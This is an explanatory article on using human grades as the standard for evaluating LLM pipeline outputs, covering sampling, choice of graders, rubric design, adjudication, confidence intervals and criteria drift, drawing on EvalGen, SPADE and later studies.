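# Human grading as ground truth for evaluating the outputs of large language model pipelines

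## What it means to grade a pipeline's outputs by hand

Grading a language model's outputs by hand means having people read each output and mark it as good or bad. Companies and researchers do this because a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, makes mistakes that its instructions do not prevent. It may invent a fact, ignore a length limit or return the wrong format on one input but not on the next. Teams then use the marks as the standard for later measurements, including tests of software written to find the mistakes automatically.

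An LLM pipeline is a fixed prompt, or a chain of prompts, that a program runs over many inputs to get one output for each. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper on generating automatic checks, gives the example of a film streaming service. The developer writes a template that instructs the model to write a personal note on why a user should watch a film, with gaps for information about the user and the film. The program fills the gaps, sends the finished prompt to the model, stores the note and moves on to the next user and film. Because the instruction never changes, every note has to meet the same requirements, and it makes sense to ask what share of them do.

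A developer who reads a batch of these notes might find one that refers to a film the user never watched, one that mentions the user's race and one that is far too short. Each of these notes fails a criterion, which is a single requirement that an output must meet. A rubric is a written list of criteria with instructions for applying them. Developers usually respond to a fault by adding an instruction to the prompt, such as "do not mention race", but the model may still fail to follow it on some inputs.

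For that reason developers also write assertions, which are automatic checks that return pass or fail. An assertion can be ordinary code, such as a few lines of Python that fail any note over 100 words. Other criteria are harder to define. For "the note should be concise", Shankar and colleagues describe one possible assertion that allows at most three sentences, another that allows at most 25 words, and another that prompts a language model to judge whether the note is concise. A language model used to grade outputs in this way is called an LLM judge. These assertions could easily give different results for the same note, and someone has to decide which result is right.

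That someone is a grader, a person who reads an output and marks it. (Usage varies. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from the company that makes the Claude models, "grader" covers any logic that scores an output, including code.) The final human mark on an output is its gold label. Where one person grades, the gold label is simply that person's mark. Where several people grade and disagree, they need some way of settling on one. The pass rate is the share of outputs marked good. If *y*ᵢ is 1 when output *i* is good and 0 when it is bad, then for *n* outputs

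pass rate = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ) / *n*.

The arithmetic is trivial. Nearly all the difficulty lies in the *y*'s.

### Why a human mark stands in for an answer key

Some tasks have an answer key. If the question is what a company earned in its third quarter, a program can compare the model's figure with the correct one. If the task is to fix a bug, a program can run the tests and check whether they pass.

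Most text-writing pipelines offer nothing of the kind. A developer could write a reference answer, an example of a correct response, for each input and measure how closely each output resembles it. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE do this by counting overlapping words and phrases. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, explains that this approach fails on open-ended tasks because several responses may be equally good for different reasons, and responses that look alike may differ in truthfulness or safety. Both problems would affect the film notes. An excellent note might share hardly a phrase with the reference for the same film, and so score badly. A note that copied the reference but swapped in a film the user had never seen would score almost perfectly.

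A grader compares the output with the input and the criteria. To grade a summary of a medical consultation, for instance, the grader needs a record of the consultation, because a summary can read well and still report the wrong dose. The grader can also notice faults that the criteria don't list.

A human grade depends on the grader, on how they read the rubric and even on the outputs they have already graded, whereas a teacher's answer key is set before the exam and stays the same whoever does the marking. Earlier outputs matter because grading tends to change people's criteria, an effect that Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. Anthropic lists "gold standard quality" among the strengths of human grading, while *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes human labels as an imperfect gold standard, prone to error.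 Both descriptions can be accurate, because a human grade can be the best measurement available for an open-ended output and still be wrong a fair amount of the time.

### What teams do with the marks

The most obvious use of hand grading is to estimate a pass rate. A team that wants to know whether a pipeline is fit to release, or whether a new prompt beats the old one, grades a sample of outputs and counts how many pass. Grading each output as good or bad is enough for this, provided the sample comes from inputs like those the pipeline will receive in practice.

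Graders also read outputs to find faults, and then the reasons for a mark matter more than the mark itself. *AI Evals*, a guide for software teams by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar (who also led the two 2024 papers), recommends writing free-form notes on whatever looks wrong, grouping similar notes into categories and counting the failures in each. A team can do much more with the resulting list of the particular ways its pipeline fails than with the knowledge that 30% of outputs are bad.

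The remaining use of human grades is to test automatic checks. No team can read every output of a pipeline that runs thousands of times a day, so it uses assertions and LLM judges and needs to know how far to trust them. To find out, it runs each check on outputs that people have already graded, then counts how many bad outputs the check catches and how many good ones it wrongly fails. This can't fully prove that a check is reliable. Shankar and colleagues point out that aligning a judge completely with a person's preferences would require the person to label every output, which would make the judge unnecessary. Teams therefore grade some outputs and assume that the check behaves similarly on the rest.

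### Two pipelines and 184 graded outputs

Shankar and colleagues built two pipelines small enough to follow in detail, and they published both prompts in full. They needed human grades for the outputs to test EvalGen, their tool for helping developers write assertions.

The medical pipeline extracted facts from 84 transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients. The prompt listed six items to find:

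- the chief complaint
- the history of the present illness
- the physical examination
- the symptoms
- any new or changed medications, with doses
- the follow-up instructions

The prompt required a bulleted list of around 150 words, with "N/A" for any value missing from the transcript. It also required the output to leave out personally identifiable information, such as name, age, gender and ID, and to refer to "the patient" instead.

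The transcripts came from *Aci-bench* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built for research on automatic note-taking. The patients were invented. Medical experts wrote some of the conversations, and for others a doctor and a lay volunteer acted out a visit from a list of symptoms. So when the pipeline let a name through, it exposed nobody, and the graders were marking a breach of a rule. The rule was still a fair test, because the model had to keep the clinical facts while dropping details that doctors habitually put in the same sentence. According to the prompt, each input contained a medical note as well as the dialogue, and notes in this dataset can include phrases such as "John Smith is a 53-year-old male". The model also had to compress the conversations, which average about 1,300 tokens (word-like units) across the dataset.

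The product pipeline wrote sales descriptions for 100 Amazon products from their details and customer reviews. Its prompt had more requirements. The description had to suit search engines, use the active voice, cover features, benefits and selling points without overpromising, and use Markdown (a simple formatting language) with relevant subheadings. It could not contain links, invented quotations or generic language, or mention the product's weaknesses. It had to be around 200 words long, and no more than 300.

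The ban on weaknesses shows how much a gold label depends on whose purposes it serves. Shankar and colleagues explain that negative remarks would hurt sales, so a description had to stay positive even when the reviews were bad. A shopper might well prefer a description that mentions the broken zip, but that description fails under this prompt.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo produced all the outputs, and two of the paper's authors graded them.

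| | Medical pipeline | Product pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 84 doctor-patient transcripts | 100 Amazon products with reviews |
| Length in the prompt | around 150 words | around 200 words, at most 300 |
| Marked good | 57 (68%) | 51 (51%) |
| Marked bad | 27 | 49 |
| Common faults | personal information | bad reviews, excessive length |

The paper lists the common faults but does not count them, so readers can't tell how many of the 27 bad medical outputs leaked personal information. "Bad reviews" here means negative material from customers' reviews that appeared in the description. All the listed faults break explicit instructions in the prompts.

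A pass rate of 51% measures whole outputs, and a model can follow most instructions most of the time yet still produce a bad output on nearly every second attempt. The product prompt contains something like fifteen requirements, depending on how one splits the sentences. If a model met each of fifteen requirements 96% of the time, and the failures were independent, then 0.96¹⁵, or about 54%, of its outputs would meet all of them. This calculation doesn't reconstruct what GPT-3.5-Turbo did, because real failures tend to cluster and a human grader probably forgives a slip in some minor requirement.

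The grades deserve some caution. Neither the preprint of April 2024 nor the version published that October at UIST, a conference on user interfaces, reports how often the two graders agreed or how they settled disagreements. "Two of the paper authors manually graded all LLM outputs" may even mean that they divided the work between them. The graders had developed the pipelines themselves, which helped because they knew exactly what they wanted from an output, but no outsider confirmed that their reading of the prompts was a natural one. Some instructions can be read in different ways. For example, "around 150 words" doesn't specify when a summary becomes too long, so two careful people could disagree about a summary of 180 words.

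Even if every mark were correct, samples of 84 and 100 outputs would give the underlying pass rates only to within about ten percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. According to the preprint, Shankar and colleagues also ran each pipeline once per input. Model outputs vary from run to run, so a second run might have produced a good summary of a transcript that the first run summarized badly. The paper does not report how often that would happen.

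The figures of 68% and 51% are for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023-era model, and are a poor guide to how a current model would handle the same prompts. The example is still useful for its method, because anyone can read the two prompts, the faults the graders found, and the results of testing automatic checks against the graders' marks.

*AutoMetrics* (2025), a paper by other researchers on generating automatic metrics, uses the 100 product descriptions and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels as one of five datasets in its main comparison with human judgment. If the original graders mislabeled a description, a metric that scored it correctly would lose credit.

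## Choosing the outputs, the graders and the question

Shankar and colleagues graded every output of their two pipelines. A team whose pipeline produces thousands of outputs has to draw a sample first. It then chooses graders, writes the question they will answer, has them grade independently and settles their disagreements (adjudication). Finally, it freezes the labels so that nobody can change them later to suit a result.

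Most papers explain how they chose the outputs, the graders and the question in a sentence or two. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) documents every step. The outputs were 2,160 conversations in which a language model handled requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and could change bookings and orders in a database. To test four automatic checks against human grades, Im had two people each grade the same 120 conversations. The two graders disagreed on at least one point in 62 of the conversations.

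### Drawing the outputs

A random sample is the safest choice for estimating a pass rate. Every output has the same chance of selection, so the sample's pass rate is right on average, even if the pipeline fails in ways nobody has thought of. But random samples often miss rare faults. If 1% of a pipeline's medical summaries contain a patient's name, more than a third of random samples of 100 summaries will include none of them.

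A targeted sample includes extra outputs that are likely to have faults or on which automatic checks disagree. Im grouped the conversations by domain (airline or shop), by the safeguards in force and by which checks they had passed, then sampled within the groups. Only 17 of the 2,160 conversations failed the LLM judge but passed the benchmark's own scoring, so a random sample of 120 would have contained about one.

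The drawback is a biased pass rate. Suppose an LLM judge fails 100 of 1,000 product descriptions, and a team grades 50 of those along with 50 that the judge passed. The graders pass 10 of the 50 that the judge failed and 45 of the 50 that it passed. The raw pass rate is 55%, which is far too low, because half the sample consists of suspects. To correct it, the team weights each group's pass rate by the group's share of all outputs:

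pass rate = (100/1,000) × (10/50) + (900/1,000) × (45/50) = 0.02 + 0.81 = 83%.

Im recorded weights of this kind, and they barely changed the estimate, though Im could not have known that in advance. Under the final labels, 68 of the 120 conversations, or 56.7%, handled the customer's request correctly, and the weighted estimate for all 2,160 was 56.8%.

The correction works only if the team draws at random within each group and knows how large the groups are. A developer who grades the outputs that customers complained about may learn a lot about the pipeline's faults, but can't calculate a pass rate from those grades alone. The same is true of a sample that balances good and bad outputs by design. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) had two people grade 400 short answers, half of them correct and half incorrect.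 This was a sensible way to test an LLM judge because it provided plenty of both kinds to compare with the judge's verdicts, but it couldn't show how often the models answer correctly.

### Sampling with only sixteen grades

Shankar and colleagues' tool, EvalGen, uses a person's grades to choose among candidate assertions. Its users grade only a few outputs before they lose patience, so it matters a lot which outputs they grade.

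The tool runs the candidate assertions on all the outputs and gives each output a score for how likely it is to be bad. Failing an assertion raises the score. Failing one that most outputs pass raises it more, because an assertion that fails nearly everything reveals little about any particular output. Shankar and colleagues call the share of outputs that an assertion passes its selectivity. For an output *e* and assertions *f*, where *f*(*e*) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, their preprint prints the score as

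σ(*e*) = Σ selectivity(*f*) × *f*(*e*).

This must be a slip, because the formula adds up the passes. According to the accompanying text, a score of 0 means that no assertion failed the output, and that requires

σ(*e*) = Σ selectivity(*f*) × (1 − *f*(*e*)).

If one assertion passes 90% of outputs and another passes 20%, an output that fails only the first should look suspicious. The corrected formula gives it 0.9, but the printed one gives it 0.2. An output that passes both assertions gets 0 from the corrected formula and 1.1, the maximum, from the printed one. An output's two scores always add up to the same total, here 1.1, so the printed formula ranks outputs in exactly the reverse order.

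Shankar and colleagues compared four policies for choosing which outputs to grade:

- Random: every output is equally likely to come up.
- Highest: the outputs with the highest scores, which are the most suspicious.
- Lowest: the outputs with the lowest scores, which failed no assertions, or only ones that most outputs fail.
- Alternating: high and low scores in turn, in the hope of a mix of good and bad.

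They ran ten trials of each policy on each pipeline, with 16 grades per trial and the same candidate assertions throughout. They then measured how well the chosen assertions matched the human grades across the whole dataset. The results of random sampling varied widely. The other policies did better overall, but alternating, which they adopted for their user study, did not consistently beat the rest.

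Much of the scatter is due to chance. The medical pipeline produced 27 bad outputs out of 84, so a random sample of 16 contains about five bad ones on average, but could easily contain anywhere from two to eight. If there are only two, an assertion can catch none, one or both, and the tool may pick a poor assertion because it happened to catch one.

The test's design explains the rest, because the three score-based policies are deterministic and select the same 16 outputs every time when the assertions are fixed. All ten trials of each policy therefore give the same result. In live use, the scores change as the person grades, so the results would vary somewhat. The experiment is good evidence that grades on 16 randomly chosen outputs are too few to rely on, but it is weaker evidence for the alternatives, which had only one result each on two pipelines.

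Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) also found in *Metric Match* that random selection does poorly when people can grade only a few outputs. They wanted to estimate how closely an LLM judge's scores follow human scores. Their method draws 20 random subsets of outputs and measures how well the judge agrees with other language models on each. People then grade the subset where that agreement is closest to its value on the full dataset. Across 15 datasets, this cut the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection.

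*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses human grades to correct the bias in a judge's scores, and the correction assumes that the team drew the graded outputs at random. Targeting particular outputs for grading breaks that assumption, so the correction is no longer guaranteed to work. A team that needs a defensible pass rate should keep a random batch and record any targeted grades separately.

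### How many outputs to grade

The textbook 95% interval for a pass rate, the Wald interval, is *p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the pass rate among *n* graded outputs. It breaks down when nearly everything passes or nearly everything fails. If 20 outputs out of 20 pass, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if 20 grades had proved the pipeline perfect. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval instead, which has

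centre = (*p̂* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

In the medical pipeline, 57 of 84 outputs passed, so *p̂* is 0.679. The interval's centre is 0.671 and its half-width is 0.098, so it runs from about 57% to 77%. In the product pipeline, 51 of 100 passed. The centre is 0.510 and the half-width is 0.096, so the interval runs from about 41% to 61%. Although the two intervals overlap slightly, a direct test of the difference gives a *p*-value of about 0.02, which is evidence that the pass rates differ.

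Arawjo simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals at this size. They are computed by resampling the graded outputs many times, and they were too narrow in nearly all the simulations. The software that accompanies the paper reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

Halving the width of the product pipeline's interval would take about 400 grades instead of 100. The formula assumes that the outputs are independent. Im's 2,160 conversations came from 90 tasks, each run 24 times, and runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Im therefore treated the task as the unit when calculating intervals. A team that runs its pipeline five times on each of 20 inputs learns less than it would from running it once on each of 100 inputs.

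Shankar and colleagues graded all 84 outputs and marked 68% of them good, so that figure is exact for this set. The interval matters for estimating how the pipeline would do on further transcripts of the same kind.

### Who should grade

Developers are the easiest graders to find and know best what the pipeline is for. They also have the most obvious conflict of interest, because a high pass rate reflects well on their work. A developer who wrote the prompt may also, without meaning to, read an ambiguous output the way they intended it. Research teams have the same problem. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, the two people who graded the models' answers had also written the questions. In the airline and shop study, the two graders were Im and a product manager at the same organisation who had not helped design the study. The paper lists their shared employer as a threat to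 validity.

Domain experts can catch errors that a developer would miss, such as a plausible but wrong dose. For *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians through the freelance platform Upwork to grade answers to patients' questions. They chose candidates by credentials, ran two pilot studies in which the physicians had to explain large disagreements, and paid $25 an hour. The physicians took about four minutes to grade a whole answer, so each answer cost $1.66. It would cost about $33 at $500 an hour, the top rate that Unell and colleagues cite for oncologists. At four minutes each, grading 84 medical summaries would cost around $140 at the lower rate and $2,800 at the higher.

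Even experts can disagree when a task is ambiguous. In *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026), two domain experts agreed less with each other than one of them did with a non-expert.

Crowdworkers, whom teams recruit through online platforms, are fast and have no stake in the result. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that crowdworkers finished each study within two days, at about £0.41 per example marked by three people, while students working for course credit took several weeks. But discarded work can raise the price. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" in a sentence was singular or plural. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of their 41 crowdworkers, mostly because of inattention, but still had to pay them, so the cost per 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33.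 Local students cost $68.75 and were more accurate.

Graders' lack of knowledge is a bigger problem than their cost. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that crowdworkers' ratings of summaries did not track experts' ratings on any of four criteria. On *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 crowdworkers agreed only weakly with one another, and the researchers suspected that the crowdworkers lacked knowledge or time.

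Careful recruitment may help. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) restricted essay grading to crowdworkers with a master's degree or PhD, who were shown a strong and a weaker essay with scores attached. Graders were also told that they would be more likely to receive a bonus if their scores resembled other graders' scores. The bonus rule discourages careless grading, but it penalises anyone who notices a false claim that the others have missed.

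For most business pipelines, the sensible graders are probably one or two people who know the subject and did not write the prompt. Crowdworkers suit criteria that any attentive reader can apply, such as whether a product description contains a complaint.

A team must also decide how many people grade each output. If it can collect 200 marks, grading 200 outputs once gives a narrower interval than grading 100 outputs twice, but the team then can't tell how much the marks depend on the grader. A common compromise is to have a second person grade a subset. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 responses and a second expert labelled 100 of them.

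### What to ask

The simplest question to ask graders is whether the output is good or bad. Each answer takes one click, and the answers give a pass rate directly. But the grader has to keep every requirement in mind at once, and three of the nine developers who tried EvalGen found this hard and wanted to grade one criterion at a time. A bad mark also doesn't show what was wrong. In the product pipeline, it might mean that a customer's complaint got into the description or that the description ran to 350 words.

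Grading each criterion separately fixes both problems but takes more clicks. Im asked three yes-or-no questions about each conversation: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with company policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. Nobody gave an overall mark, and a conversation counted as good overall only if all three answers were yes. With narrow questions and a clear rubric, graders can agree closely. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers marked 200 yes-or-no rubric items and agreed on 94.5% of them.

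Grading an output in smaller pieces can reduce agreement on some criteria. Bologna and colleagues had their physicians grade some answers whole and others sentence by sentence. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, grading by sentence raised agreement on medical correctness from 0.74 to 0.90 but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to 0.32. A physician can check a single sentence against medical knowledge, but its relevance often depends on the sentences around it.

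Grading six sentences took nearly twice as long as grading the whole answer. Bologna and colleagues found that grading three sentences gave much the same ratings as grading six, for half the work. Grading only three would be a bad idea when a single fault can ruin an output. If one of the six sentences contains a patient's name, a grader who sees three at random will miss it half the time.

Rating scales let graders express degrees of quality. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had the same 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on three scales. The table gives agreement as an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

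| Scale | Reliability of the 12 students' average | Agreement between students' and models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.840 |

The scale made little difference to the students as a group. But averaging over 12 people hides most individual inconsistency, so this result may not hold for a team with two graders. Agreement between the students and the models varied more with the scale. It was highest on the 0–5 scale overall, but on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, it was highest on the 0–10 scale. Students could give fractions such as 3.5 on every scale, so the study tested the range of the scale more than the number of options. It did not include a pass/fail question.

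To calculate a pass rate from a scale, someone still has to decide whether a 3 out of 5 is good enough. Graders may also use the extra options inconsistently. Bologna and colleagues started with five options and merged them into three because the distinction between "agree" and "partially agree" added variability without adding anything useful.

Side-by-side grading avoids the cutoff by asking which of two outputs is better. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that this often produces higher agreement than absolute scores because the task is simpler. It can still be slow and difficult. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts in each occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work against one another. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Side-by-side grading suits a team choosing between two prompts,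 but it can't give a pass rate, because the better of two outputs may still be unusable.

A longer rubric is not necessarily better. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that people given very detailed written rules tended to fall back on intuition. The paper uses this finding to argue for labelling with language models. A team that wants human judgment could instead shorten the rubric and add a few graded examples.

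### What the graders should see

Graders need the output, the input that produced it, any source material and the rubric. Im gave both graders the company policy, the customer's circumstances, the whole conversation and a record of every change to the database. Without that record, they might have passed a polite conversation in which the agent cancelled a booking it wasn't allowed to cancel.

Im withheld the name of the model, the safeguards in force and the verdict of every automatic check. Hiding the model matters most when a team is comparing models or prompts, since graders who expect the newer one to be better may rate it higher. In *AI-Generated Slides* (2026), students could not reliably tell AI-made lecture slides from human-made ones and rated the two about equally, but they tended to give lower ratings to slides they suspected were AI-made. The correlation was weak, and students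 may instead have suspected AI because they already disliked the slides.

Graders should not see automatic verdicts, because people tend to shift their answers towards a suggestion, as *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found with crowdworkers. Pre-filled labels save time but carry the same risk. In *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026), a study of people seeking legal help from chatbots, the two reviewers corrected existing labels instead of starting from scratch, and the paper acknowledges that this may have influenced them.

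Whether to show graders a reference answer depends on the question they are asked. Chauhan and colleagues showed the reference answer because their graders had to decide whether a short answer matched it. Im hid the benchmark's answer key because the human grades had to be independent of all four checks under test, and one of those checks relied on the key fully and another in part.

The order of outputs can also affect their grades. Graders get tired, which may put a prompt at a disadvantage if they see all of its outputs last. Bologna and colleagues shuffled the questions within each batch for this reason.

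### Settling disagreements and freezing the labels

Before the main round, graders can try out the rubric on a small practice batch. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training specialised models, recommends filling this batch with varied and difficult cases, so that differences in interpretation are found before the experts have spent most of their time. The graders then work separately, because if they confer, their agreement doesn't show that they would have reached the same grades independently.

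Im's graders agreed least often about policy compliance. Following a procedure Im had set in advance, they met once to clarify that criterion and then graded it again, separately. They decided to judge compliance by how things stood at the end of the conversation, so a misstep that the agent later corrected did not count. They met again to go through the 62 conversations on which they still disagreed about something, decided each point on the evidence and wrote down the reason.

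Disagreement was less common in *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, whose two reviewers had to discuss only 14 of 200 conversations. But they were checking existing labels, while Im's graders had no labels to start from, answered three questions each time and worked on a sample chosen partly because the automatic checks disagreed.

When graders resolve disagreements by discussion, the more stubborn or senior person may win. *Thomson* recommends sending deadlocks to a neutral expert. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, used a senior researcher in this role when two graders could not agree. Where three crowdworkers provided labels, it used the majority label, and the senior researcher decided the 4.2% of cases in which all three differed.

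A majority vote can also leave the decision to language models, which makes the resulting label a poor standard for testing an LLM judge. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-examined disputed labels and could see the verdicts of two language models. If the two people could not agree, the final label was decided by a majority of five votes: theirs, the two models' and the original label. On a yes-or-no question, the votes of two people who disagree cancel out, so the result depends on the models' verdicts and the original label.

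After adjudication, the team should store the final labels with each grader's original marks, the written reasons and the rubric version. Im published all of these. The original marks are needed to measure agreement, because the final labels don't show where graders disagreed.

The frozen labels should also be kept from any person or program tuning an automatic check. A judge will look better than it is if its developers adjust its prompt to match the same labels they later use to test it. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), researchers kept 4,032 expert labels from 110 tutoring sessions separate from the data they used to revise the model's instructions. Teams with a few dozen grades will find it hard to set half of them aside, but otherwise they would be testing the judge on the labels used to tune it. The labels also apply only to the outputs that were graded, so if the team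 changes the pipeline's prompt or model, the new outputs need their own grades.

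## How criteria change while people grade

Frozen labels are only as good as the criteria used to assign them, and most developers don't have a full set of criteria when they begin. They learn what they want from a pipeline partly by seeing what it gets wrong, first while revising the prompt and then while grading.

### Criteria in a prompt's edit history

For *SPADE*, Shankar and colleagues collected 19 pipelines from users of LangChain, a company that helps people build them. The tasks ranged from workout summaries to a statistics tutor, and each pipeline came with three to 11 versions of its prompt. The researchers compared each version with the one before and sorted the edits into types. About 35% of the types they assigned were structural, meaning the edit tidied the prompt's layout or specified an output format. The other 65% were content-based, meaning the edit changed the task itself,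 for instance by telling the model what to mention or leave out, or what tone to take.

Many edits translate directly into a criterion. The paper illustrates this with seven versions of the film-recommendation prompt:

| Version | Edit to the prompt | Criterion it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a personalised note on why the user should watch the film | The note suits this user |
| 2 | Add: include elements of genre, cast and themes that match the user's interests | The note refers to those interests |
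| 3 | Add: keep the note concise | The note is concise |
| 4 | Change "concise" to "concise, not exceeding 100 words" | The note has at most 100 words |
| 5 | Replace the version 2 instruction: mention the genre and any cast shared with films the user has watched | The note gives the genre, and the shared cast members are correct |
| 6 | Add: mention any awards or critical acclaim | The note mentions awards or acclaim |
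| 7 | Add: do not mention race, ethnicity or other sensitive attributes | The note mentions none of these |

A grader who has the history still has decisions to make. In version 6 the developer asks for "any" awards, so a note on a film that never won one should presumably pass, although it would fail the criterion in the table. In version 5 the developer drops the request for matching themes but may still want them. Shankar and colleagues point out that developers often delete instructions to save money but expect the same behaviour, which is why the researchers analysed every version of a prompt, not just the last.

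Some edits, such as changing "discuss" to "explain", imply no criterion. A more serious limitation is that the history includes only the faults that a developer noticed and tried to fix in the prompt. The researchers' sample of pipelines was also incomplete. After they released part of SPADE as a web app, people ran it more than 2,000 times, and many of the new prompts included an instruction, absent from the original 19 pipelines, not to reveal how the pipeline worked, for example by naming the database it had queried.

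### Nine developers and 100 tweets

The term "criteria drift" comes from a study in which nine people tried EvalGen. Shankar and colleagues recruited them through a Twitter post, taking the first who had built LLM pipelines for a company or product. Each had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of assertions while thinking aloud on a video call.

The practice pipeline prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. The prompt excluded hashtags as entities. Seven participants had EvalGen suggest criteria before they graded anything. The other two graded five to ten outputs first, and both found this useful. One of them noticed "some rules that aren't included in the prompt". A participant who hadn't graded any outputs first regretted it and said, "you should enforce that we all look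 at at least 20 examples first."

Five of the nine graders wanted to add a criterion after seeing an unexpected kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two of them required extracted entities to be proper nouns. At first they failed any output that contained another kind of entity, but after seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

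A change like this can greatly alter the pass rate even when the pipeline stays the same. Suppose every output lists three entities, and each entity independently has a 90% chance of being a proper noun. Under the "all" rule, 0.9³ = 73% of outputs pass. Under the "most" rule, only two of the three entities must be proper nouns, so 97% pass.

The study doesn't show whether the two participants were wrong to relax the rule. They may have realised that their criterion was stricter than the task, since the prompt asked for well-known entities and never mentioned proper nouns. Or they may have got used to the model's faults and lowered their standards.

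The hashtag rule was ambiguous. One participant noticed that some outputs copied a hashtag such as #justdoit, while others turned #Nike into plain "Nike", and began to wonder whether removing the symbol was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Two others disagreed about what they wanted. One did not want Nike extracted at all if it appeared only as a hashtag, and the other wanted it extracted without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same assertion, which only checked for the # character and matched the grades of the participant who wanted the symbol removed, but not the other's.

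One participant twice marked an output bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. Shankar and colleagues call this "good labeling practice, perhaps", but bad for aligning assertions with what the person wants. The resulting marks would look reliable because similar outputs get similar grades, but an assertion chosen to fit them would enforce a rule the grader no longer held. Several other participants instead went back and changed their earlier grades, which is the better solution.

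### Could the criteria have been fixed in advance?

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine criteria before judging outputs, but their study supports a weaker claim. The nine participants were volunteers who answered a post about validating LLM judges, so they are not a cross-section of developers. Most worked with a prompt that somebody else had written, and a developer who has spent months on a pipeline may start with firmer views. No participant began with a carefully written rubric, so the study can't show that one would have failed. Some criteria can also be set before anyone sees an output, such as a 100-word limit for a text field that holds only 100 words.

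The sessions were also short, and participants' criteria might have settled after another hour or two. The paper argues in response that new outputs would keep prompting changes, because participants changed their criteria to fit the particular outputs in front of them. It compares grading to the law, where courts never fully settle their criteria because new cases keep arriving. Any change to the model or prompt would also produce new kinds of output.

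This reply is plausible, but it rests on an analogy to courts and on 40-minute sessions. Courts decide most cases under rules that hardly change from year to year. If the first hundred outputs reveal most of a pipeline's faults, the next hundred should reveal few new ones, and criteria drift would slow even if it never stopped.

Studies over longer periods give the reply some support. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) described much the same effect a decade earlier and called it concept evolution. According to *better machine learning through data*, a set of slides on this work, nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, and were consistent on an average of 81.7% of them. Six of the nine changed their labels significantly more often in one direction than the other, whereas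 careless mistakes should go in both directions about equally.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same human-written idea in both. The two sets of overall scores for that idea agreed moderately, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance, and the weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. Despite its title, the paper is better evidence that people score inconsistently than that their standards move in one direction. It also provides little evidence about whether people adopt new criteria, because everyone scored the same eight qualities in both rounds.

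The largest study, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), does find a steady shift. It analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and say which is better or that both are bad. The study kept only votes on models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% overall. In the 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. Voters who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, but turnover doesn't explain the whole rise, because the share also rose by 2.30 points a month when the same voter judged the same pair.

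Those voters had no rubric and wrote their own prompts, which may have become harder in ways that the researchers' controls missed. A grader with written criteria and a fixed set of inputs would probably drift less. Still, the voters' standards showed no sign of settling over 15 months. Arena voters became stricter as better models appeared, while the two participants with the proper-noun rule became more lenient after seeing more of one model's output, so a team can't correct for drift by assuming that it always goes the same way.

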